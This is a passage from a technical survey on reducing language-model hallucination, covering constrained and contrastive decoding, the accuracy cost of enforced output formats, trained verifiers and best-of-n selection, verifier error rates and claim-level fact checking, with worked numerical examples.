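which is positive exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. A target of 50% costs one point per mistake and a target of 90% costs nine. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that does well at every target has to know when it is likely to be right, which is the ability that the signals above try to measure from outside.

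The mathematics of this part is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmark scoring. That is an empirical question, and Kalai and colleagues do not report an experiment that changes the scoring, retrains a model and counts its guesses.

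## Decoders that reweight or restrict the next word

An uncertainty score only marks the model's text as doubtful, but a decoder can change the text by adjusting the next-token probabilities before it picks each token. It can rule out some tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, or reweight tokens by raising some probabilities and lowering others. Ruling tokens out guarantees that every finished answer meets some constraint, but not that the answer is true. Reweighting offers no guarantee, though some versions are designed to make answers more truthful.

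### Masking forbidden tokens

The developer first specifies which outputs are legal. The specification may be a list of permitted names, a schema (a description of the fields a data record must have) or a grammar, which is a set of rules that defines exactly which strings are allowed. Software compiles it into a state machine that tracks how far the text has got and what may come next. Nested structures, such as brackets inside brackets, also require a memory of what is still open. At each step the decoder gives every illegal token a probability of zero, which is known as masking, and rescales the rest:

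$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{t \in L} p(t \mid x_{<i})} \quad \text{for } x_i \in L$$

Here $p$ is the model's own probability, $x_{<i}$ is the text so far and $L$ is the set of tokens that can still lead to a legal output.

Suppose a date field must have the form 2019-03-14 and the model has written "2019-". It assigns a probability of 50% to "March", 24% to "03", 16% to "3", 6% to "04" and the remaining 4% to various invalid tokens. The decoder masks every token that breaks the format, leaving only "03" and "04", and rescales their probabilities to 80% and 20%. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses a parser to find the permitted tokens from the grammar and the unfinished text. This works with both greedy decoding and sampling.

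Grammars describe characters and words, but models write tokens, whose boundaries may not match. For example, a model may usually write an opening brace and a quotation mark as one token. If the software forces it to write them as two, the model has to continue from a sequence it rarely saw in training. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) calls this token misalignment and finds that it can lower accuracy significantly. Two programs that enforce the same grammar can therefore get different results from the same model.

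Masking can guarantee some properties of the content as well as the format. It can stop a model from inventing a drug by accepting only names on a hospital's list, or from inventing a quotation by requiring the text between quotation marks to match a source passage word for word. But the model can still pick the wrong drug from the list or quote a real sentence that is irrelevant to the claim. Similarly, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that when a model chooses among functions, the grammar makes the call well formed but doesn't affect which function the model selects. The guarantee also applies only to finished output, since a record cut off by the length limit is not valid.

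A badly chosen list of allowed answers can even create errors. Suppose a model would answer "I don't know" 70% of the time, name one drug 18% of the time, and name another 12% of the time. If the list has no entry for "unknown", masking removes "I don't know" and raises the probabilities of the two guesses to 60% and 40%. These rescaled probabilities make the model look fairly confident, so anyone who uses token probability to measure uncertainty should take the values from before the mask.

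### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking checks whether a token can lead to a legal output, but not how likely it is to do so. Take a model that starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Of the continuations it would write after A, 10% are legal. After B, all of them are. Both openings can lead to something legal, so the mask leaves them alone and the model still starts with A 60% of the time. Now suppose the model writes freely and someone throws away every illegal output. The share of the remaining outputs that start with A is

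$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 1} = \frac{0.06}{0.46} \approx 13\%$$

So masking produces A more than four times as often as sampling from the model's own distribution over legal outputs would. After A, it leads to continuations that had low probability under the model. Greedy decoding is even worse, because it produces A every time.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without a grammar, it does this correctly about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 or any five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because the model gives 0 and 1 about equal chances as the first digit, and once it has written a 0, the mask forces it to write four more.

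The correct weight for a token includes the chance that things go well afterwards:

$$Q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \cdot c(x_{\le i})$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model, if it continued freely from this point, would end up with a legal output. Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality. In the example it is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. Masking in effect replaces every value of $c$ above zero with 1. Nobody can compute $c$ exactly for a real model, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

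Their repair, an algorithm called ASAp, estimates $c$ from the samples already drawn. It starts with $c$ set to 1 for every legal beginning, which is ordinary masking, so its first sample is no better than one from plain masking. After each sample, it goes back along the text, adds up the probability that the mask removed at each step, and lowers its estimates accordingly. Suppose that in the example all the illegal probability after A falls on the very next token. After the first sample that begins with A, ASAp finds that the mask removed 90% there and lowers the estimate for A from 1 to 0.1. The next sample then has a 13% chance of beginning with A. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows.

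ASAp can be slow to converge, however. In tests that drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems, the distribution had barely improved on some problems by the end. The effect on correctness was mixed. ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on problems about manipulating bits, but 73% less often on problems about manipulating text. On one problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking, while on another 69 were correct, compared with 363 for masking. ASAp brings the output closer to the model's own probabilities, which helps if the model gives the right answer a high probability. But masking sometimes happens to favour a right answer that the model would seldom have produced, and correcting the distortion then makes that answer less likely.

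Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the repair needs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, and proposes a different sampling scheme. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prepares a small classifier in advance for each grammar. The model writes 1,000 texts without constraints, and the classifier is trained on which ones are legal to estimate $c$ from the state of the parser and the candidate token. The resulting distribution was four to five times closer to the ideal one than masking's, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. This again measures faithfulness to the model, not how many answers are right. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model by reinforcement learning with the mask on, so that it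 learns to do well under the constraint.

### Reweighting by a classifier or a contrast

The factor $c$ is a special case of an older idea. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, steer a model towards any property $a$ that a classifier can predict from unfinished text. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) \;\propto\; P(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \cdot P(a \mid x_{\le i})$$

The first factor comes from the language model and the second from the classifier. Suppose the model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the classifier estimates a 20% chance that the finished text will have the property if the first is chosen and an 80% chance if the second is. The products are 0.14 and 0.24, which become 37% and 63% when rescaled to sum to 100%. If $a$ is the property of being legal under the grammar, this is the formula for grammar-aligned decoding.

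Yang and Klein found that the method helped with completing rhymed couplets, keeping to a topic and making translations more formal. None of these tasks tests factuality, which would be harder. A classifier can detect a formal tone from half a sentence, but "The treaty was signed in" is neither true nor false until the next word is added, and the classifier would then need to have learned the year. It also has to score several candidates at every step, whereas a discriminator that scores finished answers runs once.

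Two other methods need no classifier, because they compare the model with a handicapped version of itself. Context-aware decoding, which *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced, addresses answers that ignore a supplied source. It computes the next-token probabilities twice, with the source $c$ in the prompt and without it, and favours tokens that the source made more likely:

$$\tilde p(y_t) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \left( \frac{p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

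Here $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to ordinary decoding.

In the Google example from the first section, the source gives 2001 as the founding year. Suppose the model gives 95% to 1998 and 5% to 2001 without the source, and 55% and 45% with it. Greedy decoding still writes 1998. But the source has multiplied the probability of 2001 by nine, so at $\alpha = 1$ this decoder gives 2001 about 93% and writes it, which agrees with the source but is false.

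DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, tries to improve recall of facts when there is no source. A network processes text in a stack of layers, and one can read off next-token probabilities from a middle layer as well as the last. The method assumes that factual knowledge enters mainly in certain layers, so that a token whose probability rises between an early layer and the last is more likely to reflect a fact. It scores each token by

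$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_{\text{late}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

and converts the scores back into probabilities with softmax. If the last layer gives Sydney 50% and Canberra 40% as the capital of Australia, while an early layer gave them 40% and 8%, the ratios are 1.25 and 5, and Canberra wins with 80%. The ratio alone would be dangerous, because a nonsense token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a ratio of 1,000. DoLa therefore considers only tokens that the last layer already finds reasonably likely.

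*DoLa* (2023) tested four sizes of Meta's original LLaMA model. Scores improved on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They also rose by 2 to 4% over the baselines on FACTOR, where the model has to pick the correct continuation of a long paragraph from four options. Both results come from multiple-choice tests, in which the model ranks given texts rather than writing its own. The best early layers were those in the upper half of the network for TruthfulQA and the lowest ones for FACTOR, so a developer needs labelled examples of the task to choose them.

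These results are now dated. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) created the weakened version of the model differently, by switching off the parts of the network that retrieve information from the prompt. *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (2025) applied all three contrasts in a more current setting, agents that answer a question by combining several facts. Factuality results for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, partly because the methods need scores or internal values that the companies behind those models don't release.

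### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Masking guarantees the form of an answer, but Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that this guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-8B, three reasoning tasks: solving school word problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of several names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. The models answered either in ordinary prose or in a data format such as JSON, which consists of named fields in braces. In some tests the format was only requested in the prompt, while others used a setting called JSON mode that is supposed to enforce it.

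On the word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% when answering in prose, 75% when asked for JSON in general terms and 49% when given a schema to follow. Under the same three conditions, Llama-3-8B scored 75%, 65% and 49%, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 87%, 87% and 23%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored between 89% and 90% in all three. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode often matched or beat prose.

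The order of the fields explains some of these losses. On the last-letter task, every one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. The model answered before it wrote any reasoning, so the test measured the loss of the reasoning more than the effect of JSON syntax. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing failures were not the main cause, since two models lost accuracy with almost none. But 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to the word problems failed to parse, which must account for much of its steep drop in accuracy.

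Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, on the blog of .txt, a structured-generation company. He found from the published data that the prompts for the two conditions differed. One JSON-mode prompt read "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, a schema or even JSON. He reran the three tasks on Llama-3-8B with the same prompt in both conditions and a true mask in only one. With the mask, accuracy rose from 77% to 78% on word problems, from 73% to 77% on last letters, and from 41% to 44% on shuffled objects. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so its four-point gain is six answers. These results are good evidence that masking did no harm, but weaker evidence for his claim that it helps.

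Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that on two of the tasks, Kurt's "unstructured" condition also asked for JSON in the prompt and only left the mask off. That comparison therefore isolates the effect of the mask and can't show whether asking for JSON itself lowers accuracy. Castillo let the unstructured condition answer in prose, got nearly the same results on Llama-3-8B, and then tested GPT-4o mini. Each cell below gives accuracy in prose followed by accuracy with an enforced JSON schema.

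| Task (GPT-4o mini) | Tam and colleagues | Castillo, no examples in prompt | Castillo, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 94.6%, 91.7% | 94.3%, 93.5% | 93.9%, 93.0% |
| Last letters | 83.1%, 86.1% | 87.3%, 87.3% | 92.0%, 93.3% |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9%, 81.8% | 95.1%, 89.8% | 92.7%, 65.9% |

Better prompts removed nearly all of the difference on two tasks but revealed a large difference on the third, which Castillo could not fully eliminate by rewording the prompts.

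*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) varied the request for a format and the mask that enforces it separately, which earlier studies had not done. It tested six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, in four formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 showed it without the mask. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text. These results support Tam and colleagues' claim that formats can reduce accuracy, and Kurt's that the mask is not the main cause.

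About a quarter of the questions that a model answered correctly in free text came out wrong in a structured format, with or without the mask. Net accuracy fell only slightly, so many other questions must have gone from wrong to right. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance. Changes were most common where the format made an answer much shorter or much longer than it would have been in prose.

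Enforcing a format with a mask can lower accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* measured the effects of requesting JSON and enforcing it separately on three open models. Requesting it changed accuracy by between -5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, a noisy 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Kurt saw no harm from masking on a close relative of that Llama model. Differences in tasks and in masking software, including token misalignment, may explain the discrepancy, but nobody has shown that they do. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when an XML grammar was enforced, but almost nothing when it was only asked for XML. Under the grammar, it filled the answer field with valid XML text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution.

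Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when they have to answer in a set format. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano for a format without enforcing it. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a much larger loss for Haiku 4.5, which fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard mathematics problems when it had to answer in JSON, but half of its answers hit the 2,048-token limit. The schema was long, with fields for the known values, the approach and the verification of each step. With a limit four times as high, Haiku scored 84.0%, and with a schema that had a single reasoning field it lost nothing. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points under the long schema even though none of its answers were cut off, so the token limit does not explain all the losses.

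Fan's results for the largest models are less certain than they look. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, which Fan explains by spare capacity. A later repeat of the long-schema condition gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to changes on the provider's servers, but such changes would probably have affected Sonnet's other conditions too, and those stayed stable. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, a net loss of seven answers that could be due to chance. None of these tests used a strict mask.

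There is more agreement that accuracy usually improves when a model can answer or reason before it has to follow a format. Lee and colleagues let the open models answer freely, then convert the answer to the required format in a second call. Compared with doing both at once, this improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model reason in hidden text before it wrote the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. Fan's worst result fits the same explanation. When GPT-4o mini had to respond with only a function call, it could not reason first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. For the reasoning models now in general use, the format normally applies to the answer that follows the hidden reasoning, so the loss of accuracy should be smaller than the losses measured in 2024.

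So far this concerns formats that only affect how an answer is presented, but a grammar can also rule out wrong answers, such as programs that would not run. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a constraint matched to the target language helps a small model such as Gemma-2-2B more than a large one such as Qwen-2.5-32B, presumably because the large model makes fewer of the mistakes that the constraint prevents.

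### Speed and access

Masking adds little running time, because software can work out most of the legal tokens for each state in advance. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* reports little or no delay from its own method, which in many cases ran faster than unconstrained generation. Part of the gain comes from guessing several tokens ahead, which is easy where the grammar leaves little choice, as with a fixed field name. Among the repairs for distortion, Özgü and colleagues found that repeated sampling in the manner of ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking, while their trained correction took at most 1.25 times as long. Context-aware decoding has to run the network twice for every token, once with the source and once without. DoLa needs only one run, because that run already computes the early-layer values it uses. Answering first and formatting afterwards roughly doubles the number of tokens.

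Access to the model is a tighter limit on these methods. In 2023, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* ruled out services such as OpenAI's because customers could not see the probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Providers have since begun to run the mask on their own servers, so a customer can submit a JSON schema and get conforming output. Of the services that Lee and colleagues tested, only OpenAI's also enforced other grammars. A hospital that uses a closed model can therefore restrict a field to its own list of drugs. But ASAp, FUDGE and context-aware decoding need the full set of scores at every step, and DoLa needs the inner layers, so only people who run an open model themselves can use these methods.

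## Trained discriminators that score finished answers

A discriminator scores an answer after the model has finished it, so it can use the whole text, unlike a classifier that steers each token. Developers train it on answers with known labels, such as right or wrong. The system can use the score to withhold an answer or to choose among several.

### Two early designs

Google's dialogue model LaMDA used scores for both purposes. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) collected thousands of conversations between crowdworkers and the model. Three other crowdworkers then judged each response for safety, and five judged whether it was sensible, specific and interesting. The majority view became the label.

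The same network learned to write responses and to rate them. A training example for rating might contain the question "What's up?", the response "not much", the word "sensible" and the rating 1, and the network learned to predict only the rating. To score a new response, the system added the name of a quality, such as "sensible", after the response and used the network's probability for the desired rating. The network had to process only a few extra tokens, because it had already processed the conversation and the response.

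For each turn LaMDA generated several candidates, dropped those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and ranked the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

A dull reply with probabilities of 95%, 20% and 5% scores 3.10, while a livelier one with 85%, 80% and 50% scores 3.85 and ranks higher. Sensibleness alone would have been a poor way to rank replies. Thoppilan and colleagues note that a trivial program that replies "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement scores 70% on sensibleness, more than some large dialogue models.

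None of these ratings measures truth. In one conversation, LaMDA drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró. The claim is specific and interesting, but it is doubtful because Miró was active until the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. LaMDA used a separate search step to check such claims.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to score solutions for correctness in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which also introduced GSM8K, a set of school word problems. According to the summary in *V-STaR* (2024), a generator writes a number of solutions to each training problem, and each solution is labelled right or wrong. A second language model then learns to predict the text of the solutions and their labels at the same time. For a new problem, the generator writes many candidates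 and the system returns the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-n.

Verification raised accuracy significantly and benefited more from extra training data than training the generator on solutions did. Both results are now dated, since GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, solves about 94% of GSM8K on a single try. Researchers still use trained scores to choose among samples, and later work has mostly changed what the scorer evaluates.

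### Scoring the outcome or each step

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier is an outcome scorer, meaning it learns from one label per solution. These labels take almost no effort to produce when an answer key exists, but a solution that reaches the right result by a wrong method also gets a positive label. For example, striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. A scorer trained on many such examples could learn to give this method high scores.

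Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a scorer on single steps instead. Human annotators marked about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral. The scorer learned to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and the score of a solution is the product of these probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(\text{step } j \text{ is correct})$$

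Multiplying the step scores gives 0.90 for a solution with ten steps at 99% each. If one step drops to 20%, the product falls to 0.18, and the low step score marks where the mistake probably is. But the product penalizes long solutions. A sound solution with forty steps at 99% scores 0.67, lower than the 0.73 for a solution with nine steps at 99% and one doubtful step at 80%.

With 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, picking by step scores solved 78% of 500 test problems, compared with 72% for outcome scores and 70% for a majority vote. The two scorers were trained on different sets of solutions, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, but step scoring also did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, puts the share of wrong labels in Lightman and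 colleagues' collection at about 20%.

### Verifiers that write before they judge

Most early scorers read the answer once and output a number, which leaves them no room to redo a calculation. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a verifier to write out its own check first and then answer whether the solution is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the score. Since the written check varies from run to run, they averaged over several:

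$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_k)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution, and $c_k$ the $k$-th written check. This method beat score-only verifiers on school mathematics and algorithmic puzzles, but it uses far more compute because each of the $K$ checks can be as long as the solution.

A critic goes further than a score and describes what is wrong with an answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) presents OpenAI's CriticGPT, which reviews model-written code. To create training data, contractors inserted bugs into such code and described them, so the researchers knew where the errors were. Human raters then compared critiques, and reinforcement learning trained the model to write the kind they preferred. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it reported nonexistent bugs more often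 than people working with its help. The researchers could adjust its search procedure to report more problems, which caught more real bugs but also produced more false ones.

Language models with no special training as critics still often report errors that don't exist. *FinVerBench* (2026) gave models a checklist and asked them to find errors in financial statements, 62 with a planted error and 43 without. Nine of the fourteen complete runs showed a severe bias towards reporting errors. Gemma 3 27B raised a false alarm on 21% of the clean statements, Llama 4 Maverick on 51% and Llama 4 Scout on 84%. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms. A simple rule-based program also raised no false alarms, but it found only 52% of the errors. These false alarms are what the first section calls false rejections, so a system that used Llama 4 Scout as its verifier would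 withhold most of the correct statements it checked.

### What best-of-n can gain

Suppose each sample has a chance $p$ of being right, independently of the others. A perfect verifier fails only if all $n$ samples are wrong, so the chance of delivering a right answer is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At $p = 20\%$, ten samples raise it to 89% and thirty to 99.9%. This is why sampling more looks so attractive.

The formula applies to one question at a time, however, so a model's average accuracy can't be used as $p$. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right, five samples and a perfect verifier raise its accuracy to 99%. But if it is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 60% however many samples it draws. For a mixed set, the accuracy is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^n$ over all questions $i$, which is never higher than the result of using the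 average accuracy as $p$.

An imperfect verifier imposes a second limit. If the system returns the first answer the verifier accepts, the chance that this answer is right is the verifier's precision, which depends on $p$ and on the verifier's true-accept rate $t$ and false-accept rate $f$. At $p = 20\%$, $t = 90\%$ and $f = 10\%$, it is 69%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the verifier accepts an answer, but doesn't change the chance that the accepted answer is right. The limit reaches 100% only if the false-accept rate is zero.

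Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* and tested it on programming problems, with small sets of software tests as the verifier. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Some weak models could therefore never match a strong model's first-try accuracy, however many samples they drew. This result weakens the case for replacing an expensive model with a cheap one and a verifier.

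### Why resampling and abstaining differ

The first section described a model that always gets the same 600 of 1,000 questions right and the other 400 wrong, with a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens if the system resamples after each rejection, up to a fixed number of tries, and then abstains, assuming each try gets an independent verdict.

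| Tries allowed | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Questions left open | Share of delivered answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 40 | 420 | 93% |
| 2 | 594 | 76 | 330 | 89% |
| 5 | 600 | 164 | 236 | 79% |
| 10 | 600 | 261 | 139 | 70% |
| No limit | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% |

The first and last rows are the two cases from the first section, abstaining at once and resampling without limit. The second try adds 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, which may be worth it. The next three tries together add only 6 right answers and 88 wrong ones.

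The best number of tries thus depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. When Stroebl and colleagues applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests, the best number was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation.

Real verdicts on the same question are not independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, drew eight answers from a small model to each of 24,998 mathematics questions and measured whether a checker's errors cluster by question. The correlation was 0.53, which makes eight verdicts worth about as much as

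$$\frac{8}{1+7\times 0.53}\approx 1.7$$

independent ones. The checkers were simple programs that compare an answer with a key, and some of the clustering may only reflect that certain questions are harder, so the figure is indirect evidence about trained scorers. Still, it suggests that the table overstates how fast wrong answers slip through. In the extreme case, a model repeats the same wrong answer and the scorer repeats the same verdict. Resampling then changes nothing, and the 60 right answers that the verifier rejected stay rejected as well.

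### Measured error rates

Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count errors in different ways. Gupta and Joshi, for example, cite two pairs of figures that do not measure the same thing. A language-model verifier had 33.6% false accepts and 16.2% false rejections on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while a reward model (a scorer trained to rate outputs) had 2.0% and 39.2% on another set.

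The first pair of error rates comes from an appendix to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers a check of 500 answers from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The verifier wrongly accepted 168 answers and wrongly rejected 81. These are 33.6% and 16.2% of all 500 answers, but a false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The 81 wrongly rejected answers were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the false-accept rate is at least 40%.

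The counts reveal more than that. The verifier gave 249 wrong verdicts in 500, about as many as a coin toss would. If $R$ answers were right, it accepted $R-81$ right answers and 168 wrong ones, so its gain was

$$\frac{R-81}{R+87}-\frac{R}{500}$$

This is at most 1.5 percentage points for any $R$. Cai and colleagues report elsewhere that the same model scores 52% on these problems. That score gives 260 right answers, of which the verifier accepted 69%. It also accepted 70% of the wrong answers, so its gain was slightly negative. Treating 33.6% and 16.2% as true rates would put the factor $t/f$ at about 2.5, but it was close to 1. The counts cover only one verifier and one generator, so they don't show how trained verifiers perform in general.

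The second pair contains true rates. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, set aside 1,494 problems from GSM8K, kept the correct solution for half and altered numbers in the solutions to the other half. Nvidia's scorer AceMath-7B-RM accepted about 15 of the 747 altered solutions and rejected about 293 of the 747 correct ones. They tested two other reward models in the same way, one on programming problems with bugs added to correct code. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas from the first section to a model that is right 60% of the time.

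| Reward model | Task | False accepts | False rejections | Delivered per 1,000 answers | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 373 | 98% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 492 | 82% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53.0% | 23.3% | 672 | 68% |

AceMath is the best filter of the three, even though it rejects the largest share of right answers. It suits a system that can abstain or resample, but would frustrate users of a system that can do neither. The rates also depend on the cut-off that El Mansouri and colleagues used to turn the reward models' continuous scores into verdicts. A lower cut-off would accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

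The 2.0% is probably optimistic for real use, because a solution with a number changed at random contradicts itself somewhere, while a model's own mistakes tend to look plausible throughout. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without access to a reference answer accepted 32% of the wrong answers from weak generators but 83% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of the right answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and under 1% in the easiest.

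A developer who upgrades the generator but keeps the same verifier may therefore lose most of the benefit of filtering. Suppose the new generator is right 90% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones. Filtering then raises accuracy only from 90% to 91%, and of every 1,000 answers, the verifier rejects 62, 45 of which are right.

Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence that superficial text can win acceptance from language-model verifiers whatever the quality of the answer.

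### Why the top score selects for the scorer's mistakes

Picking the highest-scoring answer from many samples is riskier than accepting any answer above a threshold. A score reflects both the answer's quality and the scorer's error, so the top-scoring sample is likely to have an unusually large error in its favour. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that they include a rare case where the scorer is badly wrong.

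Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its samples, and a scorer ranks every right solution above every wrong one, with a single exception. One sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that gets the highest score of all. Best-of-n then succeeds if the samples include a right solution and none of these exceptions. With $r$ for their frequency, the chance is

$$(1-r)^n-(1-r-p)^n$$

| Samples | Perfect scorer | Scorer with the rare flaw |
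|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 88% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 37% |

The flawed scorer has an AUROC of almost 0.999, and a test with ten samples would hardly distinguish it from a perfect one. At 1,000 samples, it fails more often than it succeeds. Gupta and Joshi cite a more general theoretical result that the accuracy resampling can reach depends on how the scorer behaves at its strictest thresholds, where false accepts are close to zero, and that measurements with few samples cannot predict that accuracy.

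Cobbe and colleagues met the problem in practice. Their accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall, which they put down to solutions that fooled the verifier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve for general responses to instructions. They treated one large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller ones to imitate it, picked the best of $n$ responses with a small one and graded the pick with the large one. The true score roughly followed

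$$R = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the selected responses have moved from the model's ordinary output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each scorer. The score rises until $d$ reaches $\alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 1,000 only doubles $d$, from 1.2 to 2.4, so best-of-n reaches the decline slowly.

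Voting offers some protection against flawed solutions that the scorer rates too highly. A system can add up the scores of all samples that reach the same final answer and deliver the answer with the largest total, rather than the single top-scoring solution. In the example with 1,000 samples, about 200 right solutions would outvote one or two flawed ones with high scores. Voting doesn't help when the model keeps making the same mistake, because the wrong answer then appears in many samples, and those samples also score highly if the scorer misses the mistake.

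## Checking an answer claim by claim against sources

A scorer that shares the generator's errors may accept the same wrong answer every time. An outside document can expose the mistake if the checker finds the right passage and interprets it correctly. Systems that check long answers this way typically split the answer into atomic claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, search for evidence, and judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Then they delete, edit or flag the claims that failed.

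Suppose a model writes this about the chemist Rosalind Franklin: "Rosalind Franklin was born in London in 1920. Her student Raymond Gosling took Photo 51, an X-ray image of DNA, in 1952. She won the Nobel Prize for it ten years later." The last sentence is false. Francis Crick, James Watson and Maurice Wilkins shared the 1962 prize for their work on DNA, and Franklin had died in 1958.

### Splitting the answer

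*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made the atomic claim the usual unit of checking. The method prompts a language model to split a text into atomic claims, then reports the share that Wikipedia supports. For biographies written by the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, that share was 58%.

The Franklin draft contains six such claims. The table lists them after rewriting, with the evidence that a search should find.

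| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Franklin was born in London. | Her birthplace was Notting Hill, London | Supported |
| Rosalind Franklin was born in 1920. | Her date of birth was 25 July 1920 | Supported |
| Raymond Gosling was Rosalind Franklin's student. | He worked on his doctorate under her supervision | Supported |
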